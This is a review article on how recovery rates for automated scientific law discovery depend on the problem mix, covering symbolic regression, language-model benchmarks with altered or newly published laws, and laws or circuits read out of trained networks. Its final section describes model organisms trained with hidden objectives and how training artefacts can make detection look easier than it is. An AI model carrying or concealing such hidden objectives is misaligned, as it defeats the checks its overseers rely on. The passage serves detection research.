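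Later programs may cope better. *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints* (Tenachi, Ibata and Diakogiannis, 2023) presents a program that proposes only formulas whose units are consistent. In one example, a search for a velocity formula, this rule leaves 6 of 268 candidates. On the standard Feynman equations, the paper reports the best results of any program when noise exceeds 0.1%, and robust performance at 10%. Using units is legitimate because a physicist would normally know them. But the test used textbook equations, so its results don't show how the program would cope with irrelevant variables.

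### A benchmark with secret formulas

ERBench, the 2026 benchmark by Kahlmeyer and colleagues, has a different mix of problems. More than half of its 10,000 public formulas are synthetic, assembled at random by a computer, and 3,757 come from an encyclopedia of integer sequences. Only 211 come from Wikipedia's list of scientific equations named after people. The rest include the Feynman equations and Matsubara and colleagues' realistic versions of them.

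On the 1,000 secret formulas, PySR recovered 29% and gplearn 5%. DSR, E2E and an evolutionary program called Operon recovered practically none. The researchers ran each program with its default settings, whereas Matsubara and colleagues had tried several settings for most programs. This may partly explain why DSR did much worse here.

The PySR result is the most informative because Kahlmeyer and colleagues also ran it on 40 of the Feynman equations. It recovered 96.5% of them with 5 data points per variable and 100% with 80. They don't explain how they chose the 40, but the contrast with 29% shows how much a recovery rate can depend on the choice of problems. UDFS, a program that searches systematically through possible formulas, recovered all 40 even with the smallest samples, but this kind of search only works for short formulas.

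Kahlmeyer and colleagues also used the Feynman equations to test what makes a problem hard for PySR, and found that formula length mattered most. PySR recovered nearly all equations with one to three operations and almost none with more than 13. Longer formulas are harder to find because there are many more candidates. Tenachi and colleagues calculate that 15 symbols can form about 10⁴¹ strings of length 35. The recovery rate also fell steadily with more noise and smaller samples. Drawing the data evenly across the range, as Udrescu and Tegmark did, raised the rate by up to about 10% compared with a more varied distribution.

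The 29% may not be a better estimate of how PySR would do on undiscovered laws. Kahlmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that their selection of problems may favour some kinds of program, and that programs tuned to it could become biased towards short, tidy laws. The synthetic formulas could also be harder than real laws if, like the arbitrary formulas that Udrescu and Tegmark tried, they lack symmetries.

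### How much of each fall is case mix?

Adding noise to the data is the closest match to testing patients at an earlier stage of a disease. The law, the range and the columns stay the same, but the evidence is weaker. A person whose true glucose level is just above the cut-off is still diabetic but harder to identify, and the friction law still holds when the force meter is unreliable. The same researchers ran the same programs with and without noise, so the rise in DSR's edit distance from 0.55 to 0.82 is almost entirely a spectrum effect.

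Irrelevant variables are nearly as clear a case. The law and the useful measurements stay the same, and the extra columns are like unrelated symptoms that distract from a diagnosis. The comparison has the same strength as Einhauser and colleagues' study of coronavirus antibody tests, because one team ran the same programs on the same 120 laws. The change in the data therefore caused PySR to lose three quarters of its recoveries, although the size of the loss is uncertain because the added columns are artificial.

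The fall under realistic ranges is harder to interpret. Different teams measured AI Feynman's 53.0% and 9.2%, and differences in how they ran the program could explain some of the gap, as they probably explain much of the gap between SRBench's figure and Udrescu and Tegmark's. The target formula also changes when constants become fixed numbers. Some of the fall may be avoidable. In one problem, magnetic moments are around 10⁻²⁴ in standard units, and a program might handle them better if someone first converted them to units in which typical values are near 1. The medical equivalent would be a badly prepared sample from a patient who is no harder to diagnose.

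PySR's scores on the 40 Feynman equations and on ERBench differ more because of the laws than because of the data, much as two groups of patients differ when they have different forms of a disease. Reporting results by formula length would let a reader allow for this difference, provided the unknown law is about as complicated as the reader supposes.

Real experiments may also be easier than the hardest of these tests. A physicist who suspects that contact area doesn't matter can change it while keeping everything else the same, and can take more measurements where two formulas disagree. Benchmarks that supply a fixed table don't allow either. But many scientists, such as astronomers, have little control over what they measure. For them, success rates on data with noise and irrelevant variables are probably a better guide than rates on clean data.

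## What happens to language models' scores when the law is unfamiliar?

Language models usually recover far fewer laws when the answers are unlikely to have appeared in their training text. Part of the drop is probably because the models can no longer recall the formula. But unfamiliar laws also tend to be longer or stranger than familiar ones, so removing the familiar laws from a benchmark usually makes the problems harder in other ways too. Few studies have tried to separate the two effects.

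### The first signs of recall

*LLM-SR* (Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose formulas for symbolic regression. The model receives a short description of the problem and its variables, and writes a formula with the numerical constants left blank. An ordinary optimiser then finds the constants that fit the data best. The program gives the model some of the best formulas so far and prompts it for better ones.

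On the Feynman equations, the program reached a very low error in fewer than 20 rounds. This was suspiciously fast, so the researchers designed four new problems from physics, biology and materials science and compared the program's results on the two sets.

One comparison used perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model. A model writes text in small pieces, and a formula has a perplexity of 2 if the model gives each piece a probability of one half, or 10 if it gives each piece a probability of one tenth. Answers from one model, Mixtral-8x7B, had lower perplexity on the Feynman problems than on the new ones. Another model, GPT-3.5, cut the error more sharply in the early rounds on the Feynman problems, as one would expect if it produced the right formula almost at once.

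Both results could be explained by models recalling known laws, but they don't prove it, because the new formulas can also be harder to find. One of them, for an oscillating object, has five terms, including x multiplied by the cosine of x. Even for a model that had memorised neither formula, this one would be less predictable than the friction law F = μN and would take longer to find.

### Rearranged laws and invented terms

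Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built the 239 problems in *LLM-SRBench* to prevent simple memorisation. They made 111 of them by solving Feynman equations for a different variable. For example, Newton's law of gravity normally gives the force between two masses, but a rearranged version gives the distance from the force. The rearranged formulas are within the same range of lengths as the originals, so length alone shouldn't make them harder.

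The other 128 problems combine standard terms with invented ones. In the chemistry problems, a standard term for the speed of a reaction is proportional to the concentration A. An invented one is kA²/(1 + βA⁴), which rises with concentration and then falls. The language model GPT-4o proposed the terms, and two experts checked that the results were plausible.

The researchers ran several search methods with three language models, allowing 1,000 requests per problem. The best scores were 31.5% on the rearranged laws (35 of 111) and 28.1% on the laws with invented terms (36 of 128).

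The difference between these figures and better results on the original Feynman equations should not all be attributed to inflation. Shojaee and colleagues removed the rearranged problems that a language model could solve without seeing any data. This is a sensible way to exclude recall, but it also excludes laws that are easy to work out, because a model may not need data to turn F = mg into m = F/g. If the filter had removed 40 problems, all of which the best method would have solved, that method's score on the unfiltered set would have been 75 out of 151, or 50%. As in the set of difficult radiology cases, the selection lowers measured performance compared with a broader mix.

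Without data, GPT-4o-mini still matched 7.2% of the rearranged laws that remained after filtering. On the laws with invented terms, it matched 4.5% in physics and none in chemistry, biology or materials science, so the invented terms seem to have protected better against recall.

These figures are also an outdated measure of what language models can do. The strongest of the three models was probably GPT-4o-mini, which later came last among 14 models in tests by Huang and colleagues.

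### Published laws with hidden additions

SciLaws-Bench, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues, gives the clearest evidence on recall because it sorts its 118 problems by whether models can write the published law without data. The researchers also ran this recall test on the Feynman equations, using ten OpenAI models. On average, the models recalled 58.8% of the Feynman equations and 28.3% of the laws in SciLaws-Bench, while GPT-6 recalled 76.0% and 33.9%. If GPT-6 recovered 76% of the Feynman equations in a rediscovery test and knew what the variables stood for, its score would therefore be no evidence that it had used the data.

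To test whether the models could go beyond the published laws, the researchers altered each law. Several AI agents proposed variants of a published formula, and a judge chose one that was simple, physically plausible and consistent with the source problem. For example, one variant adds a term to a formula for how strongly the ground shakes during an earthquake, to account for the energy that rock absorbs as the waves travel.

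The researchers then put the altered law into a simulator. They fitted the law's constants to the real data and added noise based on the differences between the formula and the data. They reduced the noise where it would have hidden the law, aiming for the formula to account for at least 90% of the variation. The models started with no measurements and could request up to ten batches, choosing the input values themselves.

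A language model graded the answers on a five-level scale. An answer reaches the middle level if it recovers the published form, the next level if it also includes most of the added terms, and the top level if it gives the complete altered law.

For the 11 laws that every model recalled, 92% of the runs reached at least the middle level, compared with 61% for the 46 laws that none recalled. But the share of runs that recovered the complete altered law was 12–13% in every group. In an extreme case, the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the absorption of light to the concentration of a substance, all 14 models recovered the published form but none recovered the whole altered law.

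Complete recovery was not highest for the familiar laws, where a model already knows most of the formula. It should have been if knowing the published law helped the model work out the added terms. This suggests that familiarity raises the score for rediscovery but not for discovery.

The published form alone is a wrong answer because the data came from the altered law. On the universally recalled laws, about 80% of runs ended with the published form, sometimes with some of the added terms, but not the complete law. A test with unaltered laws would have counted many of these answers as successes.

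### What the constant 12–13% leaves open

Among the runs that recovered at least the published form, about 13% found the complete law, including the addition, when every model could recall the original, and about 20% did when none could. Models that recognise the data may stop looking too soon. Or the additions to familiar laws may have been more obscure, because it is harder to find a plausible addition to a law that scientists have studied for a century. The scores can't distinguish these explanations.

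The group of laws that every model recalled is also small. The 14 models each attempted 11 problems, and about 19 of the 154 runs found the complete law. A moderate benefit from familiarity could go unnoticed in so few cases.

The fall from 92% to 61% does not measure recall alone either, because several of the laws that every model recalled, such as the one relating an animal's metabolism to its body mass, are simple power laws that would be easy to find from data. Running a program that uses no language model, such as PySR, on the same problems would help show how much of the fall comes from recall, because any fall in that program's score could not. Huang and colleagues did not treat such programs as their comparison.

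The judge's grading also makes the 12–13% figure less certain. The judge agreed exactly with a panel of five experts on 66.7% of the answers in a validation sample and was within one level on 98.5%, but a single level separates a nearly complete law from a complete one.

Results also varied widely among the 14 models. GPT-4o-mini never recovered a complete altered law, whereas GPT-6 recovered 42% of them overall and 39% of those whose published form no model recalled, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-6 recalled about as many published laws as GPT-5.5 (33.9% and 34.7%), but its average score on the five-level scale was 14 percentage points higher (95% interval 9 to 20). So its advantage doesn't seem to come from having memorised more. We can no longer assume that GPT-6 will score low on unfamiliar laws, though it still missed more than half of them.

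Huang and colleagues also gave the models real data and checked whether their formulas fitted held-back measurements better than the best published formula did. On average, the models beat the published formula on 12% of the universally recalled problems and 36% of the unrecalled ones. For GPT-6 the figures were 36% and 59%. The models may have improved on familiar laws less often because they tend to submit a formula they know. But those laws may also be well known because they fit well, which leaves less to improve.

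However, a model can fit the data better without finding the mechanism. Across the problems, GPT-6's fit on the real data was almost unrelated to how much of the altered law it recovered in the simulator (a correlation of 0.06).

### Laws published after the models were trained

A law can also be unfamiliar because it is new. In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) took laws from 23 papers that appeared between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after the reported knowledge cutoffs of the models they tested. They based 24 problems on these recent laws and 20 on classical laws. Each problem has an original and an altered version, with the same variables and ranges.

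The table shows how often models found the exact formula from four measurements the researchers chose. The averages are for nine models, including GPT-6 Astra.

| Law | Average of nine models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, original | 58.6% | 66.7% |
| Classical, altered | 0% | 0% |
| Recent, original | 21.3% | 20.8% |
| Recent, altered | 8.9% | 9.7% |

The averages are from the paper's text. Averaging the figures for individual models gives lower numbers, about 52% for the original classical laws and 17% for the original recent ones, but the pattern is the same.

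The drop in scores from classical to recent laws is the closest we have to a direct comparison of rediscovery and discovery, because the recent laws are real and the models are unlikely to have read them. Recall probably explains part of the drop. When GPT-6 Astra received no measurements, its predictions scored 0.64 out of 1 on the classical laws and 0.32 on the recent ones. But laws in this year's physics journals are also likely to be more specialised than classical ones, and four measurements may not be enough to identify them. The comparison doesn't show how much of the drop comes from each cause.

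Zhao and colleagues interpret the zeros for altered classical laws as a sign that familiar laws may keep models from accepting unfamiliar ones. Another of their results makes this less convincing for the strongest models. In a separate task, they supplied a formula that contained both the original and altered versions of a law and asked which one was true. With four measurements, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 95% of the altered classical laws and GPT-5.6 Sol on 96.7%. These models followed the evidence against a familiar law when they were given the alternative, so their difficulty was in producing it themselves. The explanation fits DeepSeek-V4 Flash, a weaker model, better, since it succeeded on 91.7% of the original classical laws in this task but only 48.3% of the altered ones.

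Scores also depend heavily on the standard for success. With eight measurements, GPT-6 Astra's formulas predicted new values within the permitted error for 65.3% of the altered recent laws. Its most common failure was missing the exact equation, and Zhao and colleagues observe that powerful models tend to fit polynomials instead of looking for a physical explanation. The method would therefore seem fairly capable to a user who needs predictions but poor to one who needs the law.

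The researchers ran each combination only three times, and their simulators have no measurement noise. They also altered classical and recent laws by different procedures, so it is risky to draw strong conclusions from the difference between 0% and 8.9%.

### Worlds with different physics

Other researchers have put models into simulated worlds and let them run experiments. *NewtonBench* (2025) has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, all based on altered versions of standard laws. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the force of gravity falls with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), the alterations keep the units consistent, so a model can't detect them by checking units. Each area has 27 tasks, which combine three levels of difficulty, three versions of the law and three kinds of surrounding system. In the simplest kind the law stands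 alone, and in the others the model has to infer it from the behaviour of a system that also obeys known equations.

According to third-party notes on *NewtonBench*, GPT-5 had the best result, with 75.9% overall and 40.3% on complex systems. The overall score shows that an unfamiliar law isn't necessarily difficult. Changing an exponent leaves most of a familiar formula in place, and a model that can choose its experiments may find the new exponent quickly. The lower score on complex systems is a spectrum effect, because the laws are of the same kind but the evidence for them is less direct.

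Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, summarise the same results less favourably, saying that leading models score roughly 30% on complex tasks and that performance halves under minimal noise. They also object that such benchmarks mostly tell the model which variables matter. To make the problem more open, they built 22 worlds of moving particles with unusual forces. Some contain invisible particles, several species that affect one another differently, or a force whose strength changes over time.

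In these worlds, the model places test particles, receives their positions with about 5% noise and proposes a law. To pass, the law has to predict the paths of new particles with a normalised squared error below 0.1, and the model's written explanation has to score at least 0.9 out of 1 on the researchers' rubric. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 11 models, passing 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. The single-attempt figure is closer to a recovery rate, because a scientist with five different answers wouldn't know which one was right.

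GPT-5.5 predicted the particles' paths most accurately but passed fewer worlds than Claude Opus 4.7, 21.7% on a single attempt. Wiemann and colleagues think it tended to settle on a law early and adjust its numbers instead of reconsidering the law itself. The strongest models failed mainly in worlds with hidden structure, such as invisible matter or extra dimensions. This weakness matters if undiscovered laws involve things nobody has thought to measure.

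### When nobody mentions a law

In all these benchmarks, the model is told that there is something to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, removed that hint. Their benchmark, LongChang, puts a model in a simulated room with balls and boxes that it can push, throw and lift. The model is told only to explore freely and report what it learns. In 14 scenes, one physical law is different. For instance, heavier objects fall more slowly, or gravity strengthens and weakens in a regular cycle.

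A discovery counts only if the report identifies the altered law correctly and the model's own experiments support it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports met the standard for evidence. GPT-6 Astra's evidence was sound in 97.6% of its runs, but it usually described only part of the law. For example, it reported that two red balls attract each other but didn't find how the force depends on distance.

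When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra to look for unusual laws and gave it a clue about each scene, its success rate rose to 28.6%. Some of the difficulty therefore came from not knowing there was anything to look for. Giving it 500 turns instead of 100 didn't help, because it stopped after about 40 either way.

LongChang also includes a control scene with normal physics, which most law-finding benchmarks lack. Across the 12 models, the judge rejected 36.1% of the reports on this scene. Some of the rejected reports claimed that a law had changed, and others explained ordinary physics without adequate evidence. One model, DeepSeek-Flash, concluded that a grey floor tile had less friction than the rest of the floor because a ball rolled further on it. The ball had already been moving before each push, so a difference in starting speed could explain the result.

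This figure is the closest these studies come to a false-law rate, but it is higher than a strict false-law rate would be because it includes poorly supported accounts of normal physics. It also comes from a single scene. Even so, it contrasts sharply with the results on the altered scenes, where, averaged over the models, only about 5% of reports identified the altered law, with or without good evidence.

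Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) went further in *UltraDiscovery* and invented a world that doesn't resemble physics at all. Agents first learn a theory in which every visible object works independently. In fact, several objects can be the same hidden individual, which acts through them in turn. Agents must finally predict three instrument readings after a change they have not seen before.

Eleven models gave up the taught theory in 46.1% of the episodes where they had to find the replacement themselves, but none of them proposed the hidden individual in the researchers' basic set-up. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which used their makers' own agent software, got further, yet neither predicted all three readings exactly within 200 actions. A scripted route collected the evidence in only 39 actions, so a shortage of information doesn't explain the failure. Unfamiliar vocabulary doesn't explain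 much of it either, because the agents made only about one more of the 18 possible findings when the researchers described the hidden law in general terms.

### Are altered laws a fair sample?

Altered laws prevent a model from succeeding by recall, but they create an unusual mix of cases. The textbook law usually holds in nature but is always wrong in a benchmark made only of altered laws. A model that sensibly assumes the inverse-square law of gravity until it has strong evidence against it will therefore lose points whenever its experiments are inconclusive.

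With four measurements, GPT-6 Astra recovered 66.7% of the original classical laws and none of the altered ones. Its overall recovery rate would be 60% if 90% of the problems were originals, and 7% if 10% were. A scientist checking routine data is closer to the first case, and one investigating a persistent anomaly is closer to the second. The model has no single recovery rate for all problems, just as a diagnostic test has no single sensitivity for all patients.

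Scores also depend on how the law is altered. A force that falls with distance to the power 1.5 doesn't fit the usual explanation of the inverse-square law, in which an influence spreads over the surface of an expanding sphere. A model that reasons from such principles could do worse on the altered law than one that only fits curves, although the principles would help it with a real force. AI Feynman similarly did worse on arbitrary formulas than on physical laws.

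Huang and colleagues' additions seem more realistic. Scientists often improve a law by adding a term or factor that matters only under some conditions, as in the Lorentz transformation. But the judges chose additions that were plausible to people who know current science, so the benchmark may underrepresent laws that would have seemed implausible before someone found them.

In other respects, tests with altered laws are too easy. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that *NewtonBench* gives the model the relevant variables in advance, so the model doesn't have to identify them. PySR and DSR had a lot of trouble with that task when Matsubara and colleagues added irrelevant columns to the data. Some evaluations also leave out noise, including the one in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), which uses the *NewtonBench* tasks. An altered law with clean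 data and known variables can therefore be easier to find than a textbook law with noisy data and irrelevant variables.

Recently published laws are probably the best available sample, since they are real discoveries that a model is unlikely to have read about. The sample still has selection effects, because Zhao and colleagues took the laws from leading journals and most of their problems are from physics. A language model extracted the relations, and the benchmark simplifies what the papers reported. The test also relies on the knowledge cutoffs that the models' makers state. Even so, the recovery rate of around 20% on these laws is a better guide to performance on undiscovered laws than the 59% on classical laws, provided the data are as clean and as limited as those in the test.

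## Does the same problem affect laws and features read out of trained networks?

Yes, and trained networks add another difficulty. When researchers test symbolic regression on a table made from F = mg, they know which law produced the numbers. When they read a formula out of a network trained on the same table, the network may have found another way to predict F. A wrong formula can then mean that the extraction method failed, or that it worked and the network never learned the law. The best-known demonstrations avoid this ambiguity by using networks whose designers expected the right law to appear inside them.

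### Force laws from simulated particles

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) simulated groups of four or eight particles that attract or repel one another. They trained a graph network to predict each particle's acceleration. The network treats each particle as a node and each pair as a link.

For each pair, a small neural network called the edge model takes the properties of both particles and outputs a list of numbers, the message. The graph network adds up the messages that arrive at a particle, and another small network, the node model, turns the total into an acceleration. Similarly, Newtonian mechanics adds up the forces on an object and divides the total by its mass to get its acceleration. But the researchers trained the network only on accelerations, not on forces.

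They reasoned that the messages should come to represent forces anyway, if a message contains as many numbers as a force has components (two in a plane, three in ordinary space). Suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles. The node model then has to convert one message into one force when a single particle acts on another, and the sum of two messages into the sum of two forces when two particles do. Only a linear function can do both, so the messages must be the true forces, apart from some rotation or stretching. The argument fails when a message has 100 numbers, because many different messages can then produce the same force.

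To get a formula, Cranmer and colleagues took 5,000 examples of the most informative number in the messages. They gave these to a symbolic regression program, along with the particles' masses, charges, distance and separation in each direction. For an inverse-square force in three dimensions, one formula was

message ≈ (0.021 Δx − 0.077 Δy) × m₂ ÷ r³,

where m₂ is the other particle's mass, r is the distance, and Δx and Δy are the separations along two axes. Δx ÷ r gives the direction of the force along one axis and 1 ÷ r² gives its strength, so Δx ÷ r³ is one component of an inverse-square force. The formula is a mixture of two such components, as the argument about linear functions predicts.

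The researchers trained four versions of the network. The table shows how closely each version's messages matched the true forces, where an R² of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. It also shows how many of eight laws the symbolic regression recovered. The eight are four force laws, each in two and three dimensions.

| Version | Numbers in a message | Match with true forces (R²) | Laws recovered |
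|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 0.00–0.04 | 0 of 8 |
| Bottleneck | 2 or 3 | 0.95–1.00 | 8 of 8 |
| Penalty on large messages | 100 | 0.00–1.00 | 6 of 8 |
| Penalty on information in messages | 100 | 0.19–0.88 | 4 of 8 |

The standard and bottleneck versions predicted about equally well. On the inverse-square force in two dimensions, both had a test error of 1.6. Prediction accuracy alone would not have revealed that every law could be extracted from one version and none from the other.

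The problems were convenient in several ways. The data came from noiseless simulations and included every particle with its mass and charge. The researchers calculated the distances and separations for the symbolic regression program, and the bottleneck version also depended on knowing how many dimensions the world had. The program still had to ignore some irrelevant columns, such as the charges when the force was gravity. The count of eight leaves out damped springs and a force that switches on only beyond a certain distance. These may have been the hardest laws on the researchers' list, though they did recover the switching force in one case.

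The network still helped. When Cranmer and colleagues ran Eureqa directly on the raw data from six particles, it returned a meaningless formula that fitted badly.

In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) removed the need to know the number of dimensions in advance by pruning the messages during training, and their method recovered all four force laws they tried. In another experiment, they trained networks on ten data points each and recovered exact solutions for heat flow, a travelling wave and a damped oscillator. But the training also penalised any departure from the equation that governs each system, so they had supplied the law and the method found a solution to it.

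### Gravity in the solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the approach to the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They trained a graph network on 30 years of positions at half-hour intervals and kept three more years for checking. They didn't give the network the masses, so it adjusted one number for each body until its predictions fitted the data.

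The researchers' symbolic regression program compared more than 100 million formulas and chose Newton's law of gravity. The network's inferred masses were wrong by 9.1% on average. When the researchers replaced the edge model with the formula and refitted the masses, the error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from.

These data were harder to work with than the simulated particles in some respects, because the forces ranged over many orders of magnitude and the masses were unknown. But the researchers built in a lot of prior knowledge. Their network follows Newton's second law by dividing the total force by the mass, and his third law by making the forces between two bodies equal and opposite. They expressed distances as logarithms and rotated the solar system at random during training so that no direction was special. They limited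 the symbolic regression to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, which are enough to express the law of gravity.

The positions came from NASA's HORIZONS service, which publishes calculated orbits fitted to observations. These orbits are much smoother than telescope readings, and their calculation already relies on the law of gravity. The network still had to infer the forces and masses, so the test was a real one, but it was closer to a simulation than the phrase "real data" suggests.

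The average error in the masses also obscures a spectrum effect. The mass estimates were accurate for bodies that pull noticeably on their neighbours, but poor for Mercury and Venus, which have no moons, and for small moons such as Phoebe and Nereid. An object's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity, so its orbit contains almost no information about its mass unless it moves something else.

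Lemos and colleagues wrote that their result "serves as a validation that our method can discover unknown laws". They also acknowledged that the result was possible only because of the knowledge they had built in. For an unknown force, nobody could be sure which of these assumptions to make.

### Accurate orbits and the wrong law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. The transformer had 109 million adjustable weights and received only a sequence of positions. Its predictions of held-out positions had an R² above 0.9999.

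The researchers then trained the network a little further on examples labeled with the correct gravitational force, so that it predicted the force's strength. They used PySR to fit a formula to these predictions for each of five random samples of solar systems. PySR returned a different formula each time, and none was Newton's. One had the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on the other mass or the distance.

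Vafa and colleagues also ran the same procedure on a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities. PySR recovered Newton's law from it on all five samples, so PySR can find the law when the force predictions are good enough. The formula was again wrong when they trained another transformer on systems of just two bodies with similar masses, so the mixture of planets did not cause the earlier error. This time the force was proportional to m₁ ÷ eʳ.

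Unlike in the graph network experiments, the formula here describes what the transformer predicts after further training, rather than a part inside it. The original network might have contained something useful about forces that the extra training failed to bring out. But if it contained no force law, the correct result was "no law", and PySR returned a formula every time. Because the formulas disagreed between samples, even someone who doesn't know Newton's law could tell that something was wrong. A researcher with only one sample would have had to judge the formula by how well it fitted.

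Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the 450 positions of a planet around its sun and the force at 10 of them, then asked for the force at the others without mentioning that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, though newer models may do better. The three models could recite Newton's law, so the difficulty was in recognising that it applied.

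In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the transformer had failed. One cause was how its input encoded positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and an untrained network treats neighbouring bins as no more related than distant ones. Even after training, the network's representation of the bins matched their true positions with an R² of only 0.86, and without accurate positions it cannot calculate distances.

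Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own transformers continuous coordinates, and added noise to the inputs during training to keep small errors from building up. They varied how many past positions the network could use. They tested what it had learned with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, fitted to match a known quantity. The table shows the best match for the force and for the shape of the elliptical orbit.

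| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given 100 past positions, the transformer seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Johannes Kepler would have done, but given only two, it calculates something very close to the force. The version given 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing a network by the accuracy of its predictions would have favoured the one without the force law.

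The 0.9 in the table also suggests that a high probe score alone is not good evidence that a network represents the force. The version with that score apparently works another way. It probably scores well because the force on an orbiting planet is closely related to the shape of its orbit, so a probe for the force can pick up the ellipse instead.

Liu and colleagues chose two positions because Newton's equation determines the next position from only the current and previous ones. They acknowledge that probing requires knowing what to look for and that their network doesn't output an equation. The result explains a failure on a known law well, but gives little idea of how often the method would succeed on an unknown one.

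### Networks applied to unknown forces

Some applications to open problems have gone well. Cranmer and colleagues used their method on a simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos, which are clumps of dark matter. They looked for a formula that estimates how much denser each halo's surroundings are than average, based on nearby halos. The formula they found had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one that scientists designed by hand.

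To test the formula on cases it wasn't derived from, the researchers repeated the process without the densest 20% of halos. They got the same form of equation, and its error on the excluded halos was 0.089, compared with 0.142 for the network. This is good evidence that the formula is useful on unfamiliar cases. However, there is no textbook answer to compare it with, and it has seven adjustable constants where the older formula had three, so part of its improvement over that formula may come from its flexibility.

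Laboratory experiments on dusty plasmas, which are ionised gases with tiny charged particles floating in them, provide another example. *Extracting Forces from Noisy Dynamics in Dusty Plasmas* (2022) notes that researchers had reported the performance of force-inference methods only on labelled simulations, not on experimental data. In *Learning force laws in many-body systems* (2023), Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues trained their model on the three-dimensional tracks of real particles, and it fitted them with an R² above 0.99.

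The correct forces were unknown, so Yu and colleagues checked the model by using it to infer the particles' masses in two independent ways, and the results agreed. They also found that the forces were not reciprocal, so one particle can push another without an equal and opposite push in return. The surrounding gas accounts for the difference. An assumption that makes a known law easy to recover can prevent a method from finding an unknown one. For example, a network with Newton's third law built in, like the one that worked for the solar system, could not have represented these forces.

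Published successes also leave out many attempts, so a recovery rate calculated from them alone would miss failures. *Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability* (2026) is unusual in listing approaches that failed. The researchers wanted to replace accurate but unreadable networks with equations that predict whether a planetary system will become unstable. One failed approach was to use only the cases in which the network was most confident.

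### Networks with a planted answer

Researchers in another branch of interpretability look for circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out a particular task. A researcher who proposes a circuit for a large language model has no known answer to check it against. One solution is to build networks whose circuits are known.

*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that converts a short, readable program, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can then test whether an interpretability method finds the program in the transformer. Compiled weights don't look much like trained ones, and the paper acknowledges limits in realism and in what such programs can express. It is also unlikely that anyone will compile a full language model this way.

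*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 "semi-synthetic" transformers, each trained to carry out a specified circuit. Training gives them more natural weights than compiling would. Because the circuit is known, researchers can count both the connections a method misses and the ones it includes by mistake.

They found that ACDC, which removes connections to see whether the output changes, was substantially better at finding the circuits than two versions of an older technique called subnetwork probing. They found no statistically significant difference between ACDC and a method that estimates each connection's importance from gradients. Without known circuits, it would have been hard to tell whether the methods disagreed because one was wrong or because they measured different things.

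But the networks are very small, and each contains one circuit. A language model uses the same parts for many tasks, so a connection that does nothing for the task in question may serve another. The small networks have few such connections. The creators call the benchmark a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that fails on it won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. Medical researchers use early two-gate studies in the same way.

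The argument assumes that planted circuits are easier in every respect, which may not be true for every method. A method that relies on regularities that appear only in ordinary training could fail on a planted circuit and still work on a real one, just as AI Feynman did worse on arbitrary formulas than on laws of physics.

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), evaluates methods on four tasks and five models. In one part, a method must locate a circuit, and its score depends on how closely the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, averaged over circuits of different sizes. In another part, a method must find where the model represents a particular variable. The evaluators then change the variable at that place and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

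In the part about variables, the best method was distributed alignment search, which is supervised, so a researcher has to choose the variable beforehand, as with Liu and colleagues' probes for force. Methods that don't need a variable chosen beforehand would be more useful for discovery, but the one that Mueller and colleagues highlight, the sparse autoencoder, did no better than using the model's individual neurons.

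*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects helped teams competing on the benchmark to locate circuits. The set of tasks was fixed, so some of the gains may come from tuning to those tasks.

A circuit can also depend on the examples that researchers use to find it. In a popular test, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that sentences with different templates led to systematically different circuits in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. A circuit that matches the model's behaviour on one template may therefore do worse on another.

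However, an earlier study cited there found that the circuits for this task and for a question about coloured objects shared about 78% of their attention heads (a type of component in transformers) in GPT-2 Medium. That study extracted each circuit only once and had no statistical controls. Some differences between templates may also be noise from the extraction. The 2026 paper therefore proposes testing a circuit found with one kind of input on another kind, much as one might test a diagnostic program on patients from a different hospital.

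### Are planted cases like natural ones?

Planted answers are common in safety research too. A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have an unwanted property, such as a hidden objective, so that they can test methods for detecting it. A method that finds the hidden objective has achieved something comparable to rediscovering F = mg.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) warns that some kinds of training leave an obvious signature in the model's internal activations, which makes detection too easy for methods that look inside the model. Such a method might detect the signature of recent training on a narrow topic rather than the property itself, and a model that acquired the property in the ordinary way would not have that signature.

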